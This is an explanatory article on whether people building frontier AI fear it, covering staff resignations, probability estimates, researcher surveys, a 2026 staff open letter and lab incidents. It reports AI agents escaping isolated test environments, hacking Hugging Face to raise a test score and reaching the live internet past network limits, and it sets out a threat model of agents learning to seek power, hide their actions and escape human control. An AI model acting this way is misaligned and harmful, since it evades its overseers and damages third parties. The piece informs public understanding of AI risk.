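# Why the people who build frontier AI say they are afraid of it

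## What have the people who build frontier AI said they are afraid of?

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the companies' early days, some of their founders, executives and researchers have said that the technology they work on could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many of these people continue to build it. Some outsiders treat the warnings as testimony from the people who know the systems best, while others see them as marketing.

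In September 2026 the warnings reached a far larger public than before. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts Coxon's time at Anthropic at four months or less. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. A self-improving one would do the research needed to build its own successors.

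Coxon also wrote that his colleagues, the people who build AI, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He denied that this was marketing. He said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, but that he had heard the same people voice fear in private.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed Coxon's words with a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defines alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as the problem of getting an AI system to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Hubinger, who did not resign, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for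 aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Two more Anthropic researchers backed the account. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's description "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

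This corroboration shows that Coxon did not invent the belief, and that people with senior posts and something to lose will state it under their own names. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and a person who thinks AI harmless has little reason to choose that specialism. In a passage that Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway. This is hard to reconcile with his broader statement about what the people building AI believe. If many at OpenAI have not absorbed the danger, then the belief is common in some parts of the industry and much less so in others.

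The claim about private fear is harder to check because nobody recorded the conversations, but it has some outside support. Reporters at Axios say they spoke with dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Coxon's later description was more subdued. In the interview on which ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) is based, he said that staff have no time to think about the risks constantly, but that the subject had come up more often in recent months, perhaps a couple of times a week wherever in the company someone worked.

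### A record older than the revenue

The warnings began before the labs had anything to sell. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December he and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit research company with no product. In their announcement, they weighed the possible benefits of human-level AI against the damage it could do to society if built or used wrongly. The next year Paul Christiano, then a young safety researcher, co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it, and others. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, the product that made its fortune, until the end of 2022.

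These dates are evidence against the idea that the companies made up the fear to sell chatbots. Self-interest may still have played a part from the start, because an organisation without customers has to attract donors and researchers, and a mission to avert disaster can help with both.

The warnings became collective in March 2023, when tech executives and researchers published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely. He said he had long thought that machines able to outperform people were 30 to 50 years away, but now thought they might be only five years away.

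At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the best-known text of the series, a one-sentence statement that NPR's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) quotes in full. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and the leaders of the three best-known frontier labs: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date, so a person who thought the danger remote but worth some attention could sign it alongside one who expected extinction within ten years.

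In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left the company amid disagreement over how much priority safety should have. So did Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". NDTV reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at Oxford that there were still plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet". Lichtenberg cites these episodes and an open letter that more than 1,100 lab employees signed in July 2026, and concludes that Coxon repeated what more senior people had already said several times.

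The warnings of September 2026 differed from earlier ones in how many senior people spoke within a few days, and in what some of them said had changed. On the 6th, weeks after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Pachocki published his essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, posted a few hours before Coxon did: "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he was not sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Clark had apparently gone years without asking that question, so although some builders were always worried, others became worried only later.

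Christiano's position changed too. On 9 September Christiano, who had previously led alignment work at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the board of its non-profit arm. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of "a meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Three days later Amodei called for a slower pace of development in an essay, and on 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

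### Different things to be afraid of

"Doom" is a catch-all term, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes, and people who use it may mean quite different events.

Extinction, the death of every human being, is the plainest of these fears. Loss of control is broader. It means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they depend on, though in principle everyone could survive. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for the risk of either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

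Christiano's statement outlines how today's systems could lead to these outcomes. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would yield more and better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. If this loop overcame shortages of computing power and diminishing returns, half a year might bring more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the 2017 invention of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Developers also train AI agents by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power and hide what it has done, because doing so helps it to score. If both things happened, developers would have built a superintelligence without knowing how to align it. Christiano expects that people would then permanently lose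 control of it and that "most people could die".

Much depends on how strong the loop is, and Christiano calls the existing evidence on this very uncertain. He thinks full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years.

In a podcast interview in April 2023, reported by Fortune (2023), he also described a slower route, in which people first put AI systems to work everywhere, so that society cannot function without them and has no defence if they turn against it. He thought this more likely than AI coming "out of the blue" and killing everyone, which he considered unlikely. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a less final outcome, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside anybody's control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him comparing them to "autonomous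 digital corporations, or even societies".

Misuse occurs when a person or a government directs an AI system to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, and the system obeys. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and loss of control to blur, since an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator intended.

Pachocki is also afraid of concentrated power. He writes that a few people with a large computer will be able to carry out projects that would once have taken thousands of experts. Those few people could well be the leaders of the frontier labs, which distinguishes this fear from the others and matters for judging motives. A perfectly aligned and obedient system would make the danger worse, because it would do whatever its owners wanted. Coxon, quoted by paddo, touched on the same point when he wrote that the final stage of AI development "should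 not be launched from a private company's Slack".

One fear is mass unemployment. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Lab staff could lose their own jobs too, because the labs are trying to automate AI research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Pachocki and Christiano both expect machines to take over AI research, but neither describes his colleagues losing their jobs as something to fear. Pachocki comes closest when he asks how to preserve the value of being human in a world where AI could do most tasks.

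Some departing staff were mainly worried about other things. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February 2026 after two years, objected to its advertising plans and to the potential for ChatGPT to manipulate its users, according to CNN (2026). Her concern was with a company and its current customers, so counting her among those who fear extinction would overstate the size of that group.

Evidence about one of these dangers may not apply to another. For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarizes the report, they would have to become much better at long-term planning and evading oversight, among other things. This finding is a good reply to anyone who thinks a chatbot is already plotting, but it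 does not address the effect on jobs or Pachocki's concern about the systems of the next few years.

### Estimates, emotions and public statements

The word "afraid" can also refer to an estimate of how probable some event is, an emotion such as dread, or a public statement. Any of these can occur without the others.

The estimates are called p(doom), a half-joking notation for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figures are answers to different questions, though reporters often present them together as if the question were the same.

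| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI catastrophe | None given | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
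| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | Christiano |

Amodei's figure is the highest in the table and also the vaguest, since things could go very badly and still leave nearly everybody alive. Christiano's is the most exact. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies that he expects the danger to grow, to an average of roughly 6% a year in the two later years.

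In November he said on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His estimate may have risen from the 4% he gave ten weeks earlier, because he pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But we cannot conclude that it more than doubled, since he was choosing between 1% and 10%, and 4% is already closer to 10% in proportional terms. He wrote in his September footnote that such numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he does not claim to have a model that yields precise or stable figures.

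One critic quoted by Axios says more bluntly that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The objection is partly fair, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out a rate. But an estimate made without a model can still be sincere, and it can still guide what a person does. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear a head of safety at Boeing give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a comparison Axios makes.

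The best evidence of fear is what people say about particular moments. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023, after the first results that convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. The two stayed at the office, thinking about "the sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He gives no probability. Aidan Clark's post also conveys unease without an estimate. Jack Clark has published an essay about his own fear, but he offered his Oxford audience only a "non-zero chance", which also applies to many things people don't fear. Christiano, by contrast, puts the three-year risk of catastrophe at 15% in a statement that he opens by saying he is excited to join the board.

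Public statements can differ from both. OpenAI says it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", but a company cannot feel dread, and many people review such a sentence before publication. If Coxon is right, executives usually sound calmer than they feel. The essayist Solnit (2026) remarks in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* on the common suspicion that the warnings are a publicity stunt, which assumes instead that executives say more than they believe. Both could be true of different people, or of one person before different audiences.

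The distinction matters when explaining the fear, because a commercial motive could lead people to say things they don't believe, whereas a bias in how they weigh evidence would lead them to a sincere but wrong estimate. Finding the cause of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true, since someone may fear a real danger for a bad reason. People have offered five explanations, and more than one may apply to the same person.

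- Lab staff work with models that the public has not yet seen, and what they have seen there alarms them.
- Talk of danger advertises the power of the product, and may bring regulation that favours the companies already in the lead.
- Staff own shares whose value depends on AI becoming enormously powerful, which could make them readier to believe that it will and slower to conclude that they should stop.
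- Taking the danger seriously confers standing within a small, highly paid profession, whose members may also fear for their own place in the social order.
- Builders have inherited, from religion and from science fiction, a picture of AI as something above the ordinary world, and they fear it as people have feared gods and spirits.

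## How many of them are afraid?

The best way to find out would be to survey a few hundred randomly chosen employees of the frontier labs anonymously. Each question would need to name an event and a date, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still expect to lose their job by 2028. Four hundred replies would estimate percentages to within about five points, if few people refused to answer. An outside organisation would have to run the survey, because staff might not tell their employer that its product frightens them.

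Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many of the people who build frontier AI are afraid of it. The available substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general, an open letter, two sets of interviews and one company's study of its own engineers.

### Surveys of AI researchers in general

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for 2022, with 738 respondents, and for October 2023, with 2,778. All of the respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would end in human extinction or something equally bad. The figure is a range because the researchers worded the question differently for different respondents. The median estimate was about 5%, according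 to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

Of the same people, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A lab employee who talks enthusiastically about curing diseases may therefore also be frightened.

These answers are now three years old. Katja Grace, who led the work, wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", but AI Impacts had not listed them on its blog by the end of October 2025. The surveys also missed lab staff who don't publish, including many engineers and everyone in sales, and they grouped lab scientists with many academics. Academics tend to be more sceptical of rapid AI progress, so the surveys probably understate the worry among lab researchers. It is harder to guess whether they understate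 or overstate it among lab staff as a whole.

The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures from a panel of experts it surveys repeatedly. The experts seem to take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median estimates are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

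Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that every human dies within a decade at more than 10%. That is a worse event in a much shorter time, so he is far more worried than the typical panel member. The published summary has no separate figures for lab staff, so the panel cannot show whether he is unusual among his colleagues.

The answer also depends on what people mean by a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The risks include fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" here probably includes outcomes much less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

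In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind such numbers. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 18 worked in industry, counting companies of any kind.

In this group, 77% or 78% (Field's table and abstract differ slightly) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. The two shares add up to about 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of the respondents held both opinions. We should therefore not count everyone who agreed with the first statement as afraid. The industry respondents were slightly more likely than the academics to call the risks overstated, which goes against the idea that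 people in companies worry more, though with 18 people the difference could easily be chance.

Field also asked how well people knew concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. The people least concerned about catastrophe also knew these concepts least, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

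The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23. Causation could run the other way, since someone who is worried has a reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, where they would have learned the vocabulary and the concern together. Field had respondents read a short text about AI, usually a warning, and their opinions hardly changed. One short text is a weak test, but if ignorance had a large effect, reading it should have changed opinions noticeably.

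### The letter of July 2026

The closest thing to a count of worried lab staff is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which staff of the frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

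Its signatories agreed that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause. They also did not mention extinction.

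News reports give different totals because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200. Willison (2026) found 1,324 on 2 August. Two days after that, Congressman Josh Gottheimer's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), put the number at "more than 1,300".

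akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first evening. It has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki are near the top, with the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Further down are recruiters, account executives and a lawyer, so the signatories were not all researchers. Jacob Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks signed too. The warnings of September thus came partly from people whom the July letter had already counted, and we cannot treat the two as independent evidence.

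Turning the count into a share requires the labs' headcounts, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi quotes Trask's calculation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signatures, evening of 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
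| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4% |

LinkedIn gives only a rough count of a company's staff, because people write their own profiles and may not update them. DeepMind's own share is probably below 1.9%, because Google's signatories include staff outside DeepMind, among them a security executive at Google Cloud, while the headcount of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. Including the signatures that arrived over the following days would raise the overall share only to about 5%.

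About one employee in 25 signed on the first day. Those who didn't sign may still have been afraid. Many people never sign petitions, and some employees may not have heard of this one. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and says that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. Some staff may have declined because they wanted a stronger letter. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, complained that this one was "softpedaling".

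On the other hand, signing was fairly safe. Amodei had signed and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI published a supportive statement, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed. If most staff had been as frightened as Coxon later described, one might have expected more than a tenth of Anthropic to sign. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, so some evidently saw a risk in being named.

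The share at Anthropic was about three times the share at OpenAI. This is consistent with Coxon's opinion that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes as fully. It could also be because people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed and their colleagues are sharing the link.

Signing the letter doesn't necessarily mean that someone is afraid, either. thezvi takes the letter to mean that many employees are "terrified", but he also praises its wording because people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger. Seventy of the first signatories left public comments, which vary widely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how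 to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Others were much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that attempts to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any such attempt to be well prepared.

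The letter does establish a minimum. More than 1,300 people at AI companies told the public, most of them under their own names, that their industry might produce systems it could not control.

### What staff say in private

Interviews reach fewer people, but the interviewer can ask them what they mean. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on anonymous interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven were scientists at frontier labs and four were former frontier-lab scientists. The interviews focused on what happens when AI systems can do AI research, the feedback loop behind Paul Christiano's warning.

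According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives 14, which matches a chart in the study of how many ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The counts may differ because Field sorted the themes of the interviews by hand, whereas Anthropic's model Claude assigned people to the categories in the charts. By either count, more than half were seriously concerned. Eighteen transcripts contain the argument that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse, and six contain a worry about people losing their jobs or their relevance.

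All seven lab scientists said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves. One had been impressed that leaders brought up the worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so some academics may be more worried than they admit. In a lab, where leaders approve of such talk, some people may be less worried than they sound. Another lab scientist said that these discussions take place even among people who are "not believers in AGI", so an outsider who overheard them could easily overestimate how many are convinced.

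The sample leans towards concern. Field and his colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agree to discuss runaway AI are likely to take the idea seriously. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team also looked for people who disagreed, and found some. One lab scientist expected automation to come gradually and visibly, with no sudden explosion.

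Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, used a less formal method. She told 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, that she had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the frontier labs. Some were friends or acquaintances, and some were strangers. She asked how they expected AI to affect the world, and what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades and no special interest in AI.

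Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea what to tell the teenager. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" that AI will displace huge numbers of workers within the next few years and that the young will have an especially hard time. People who disagreed about the long run, including those who expected more jobs than ever, still shared this expectation. The joke about a "permanent underclass" draws on the same worry, though she thinks most people who make it do not believe it literally.

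She found no such agreement on extinction. She said a 10% chance of AI "killing everybody or something like that" was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. This is a much weaker claim than Coxon's about the people who build AI, and it could mean a fifth of the researchers or half. More often, researchers told her that the harms were real, but that an end to disease and hard labour would be worth them.

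A few people did not regard the loss of human control as a misfortune. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running the show. Another, whom she describes as very influential, said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what happened to people next year. Sun says these views are rare inside the labs. Still, a survey that measured only how likely people thought an AI takeover was would count a high estimate from someone with these views as fear.

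Sun promised not to name the researchers, so confiding in her would not help them sell a product or influence a regulator. That removes one motive for exaggeration. But nobody else can check the conversations, and some of what she heard may have been posturing, as her interviewer suggested. She agreed that some of it was hyperbole, and said she gave weight to such talk when people acted on it, for instance by changing jobs. She has also met these researchers through the social life of San Francisco, so she is less likely to have heard from lab employees who go home to their families at six and rarely think about the future of humanity.

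Anthropic's study of its own staff supports her on jobs. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers, interviewed 53 people and examined records of how staff used its coding tool, and it published the results in December 2025. Engineers said Claude made them more productive and let them work outside their specialities. Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work* reports that some also worried about losing skills, including the "atrophy of deeper skillsets" needed to write and check code, and some wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job. Shibu (2025), *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, took its headline from one engineer's remark, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job".

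The study was about work, so it doesn't show how many engineers fear extinction. It also wasn't anonymous to the company. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, is the respondent's name, and a later one is the respondent's team. People whose employer can identify them will tend to soften complaints about it. Some respondents still brought up their own redundancy, which suggests that this fear is easy to admit at Anthropic.

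### The claim that most staff do not take extinction seriously

Some people who know the labs well believe that only a minority of staff there fear extinction. In an online discussion about whether responsible employees can make a company behave responsibly, participants assumed that most staff do not believe their own leaders' warnings. That claim is based on what one OpenAI employee said was a guess. It is no better founded than Coxon's opposite claim, since both men were generalising from the colleagues they happened to know.

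But the reasons behind the guess are plausible. Most people treat their job as just a job and think about their pay, their families and whether they like their colleagues. Few Amazon warehouse workers have firm opinions about the future of delivery drones. The same employee also says that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year. If so, about half the staff have been there for less than a year, and many bring habits from Google or Amazon.

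This account and Coxon's could both be accurate because they may describe different people. Coxon worked among researchers, and Marks said that concern rises with seniority. The OpenAI employee was talking about a whole company, including thousands of people who sell software, run data centres or pay the bills. If senior researchers are frightened and most other staff rarely think about the matter, an outsider who listens only to those who speak in public will mainly hear from the frightened ones. The low share of signatures on the July letter is at least compatible with this.

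Hiring and resignations also change the proportion of lab staff who are afraid. Lab scientists told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in very powerful AI often leave universities for the labs, which raises the number of people inside who think the technology could be dangerous. The OpenAI employee said that many people who take extinction seriously refuse to join the company, and that those who care most tend to leave because of the stress. Even a perfect survey of current staff would not count either group.

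## Are they afraid because of what they have seen?

The simplest explanation is that lab staff know alarming things the public doesn't yet. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that the labs work with new models weeks before anyone else and see early training data on future models months in advance. It compares a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who watches the models improve all day and is sometimes "spooked" by them.

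A head start of a few weeks cannot explain all of this difference, because the manager gets the same model soon afterwards and is still unimpressed. Staff also use the models much more intensively and see things that labs may never release, such as failed tests and internal measurements of progress. The difference would grow if the labs kept their best models to themselves for longer.

### The evidence of 2026

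In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, inside what it called a "highly isolated environment". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models cheated. They escaped the test environment and reached the internet, where they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They then broke into its systems to improve their score.

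This surprised the public more than some of the staff. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic had disclosed a similar case in April, which one of its researchers discovered when the model emailed them during lunch in a park. The OpenAI employee's remark is the best direct support for the idea that insiders are reacting to evidence, because it means they had seen a series of escapes when most outsiders knew of one or two.

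OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for thinking that the risks were growing. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework. Only insiders could have known about that evidence at the time.

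Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second such pause in three months. It lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

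A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of concern than a worried post on X. Some details of the incident were also reassuring. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, that human reviewers received it three minutes later, and that OpenAI considered the episode less severe than earlier ones.

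The most careful evidence came in November from METR, which tests AI models and assesses their risks. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This speed-up is the beginning of the feedback loop that Paul Christiano warned about.

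The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other labs lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

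Faster progress is also different from present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. So even people with full access base their alarm on forecasts as well as observation.

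People can evidently make the same forecast, and become very worried, without seeing anything secret. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, says the report moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the same feedback loop.)

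### Does being close to a technology make people less certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials came to believe that nuclear missiles were accurate. The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems doubted the accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each one. Officials one step removed, who relied on the figures and were committed to the programme, trusted them. People further away, such as critics of the programme or supporters of rival weapons, also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is lowest among the committed users, between the engineers and the outsiders.

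In AI, the people who train and test the models would correspond to the engineers. Investors, sales staff and perhaps some executives would be in the trough. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, cites MacKenzie's work and concludes that its results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. It reports more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology.

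Researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

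The survey is good evidence that AI researchers worry about many different things, but weak evidence for a certainty trough. A wide spread of answers shows that researchers disagree with one another, but each may still be quite sure of their own answer. Also, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and most of them had probably never trained a frontier model, so many could be one step removed from the work in MacKenzie's scheme.

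The question also asked people to pick a single worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still pick misinformation, because it is already happening. This could be why so few chose existential risk, even though far more of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought it was a serious possibility.

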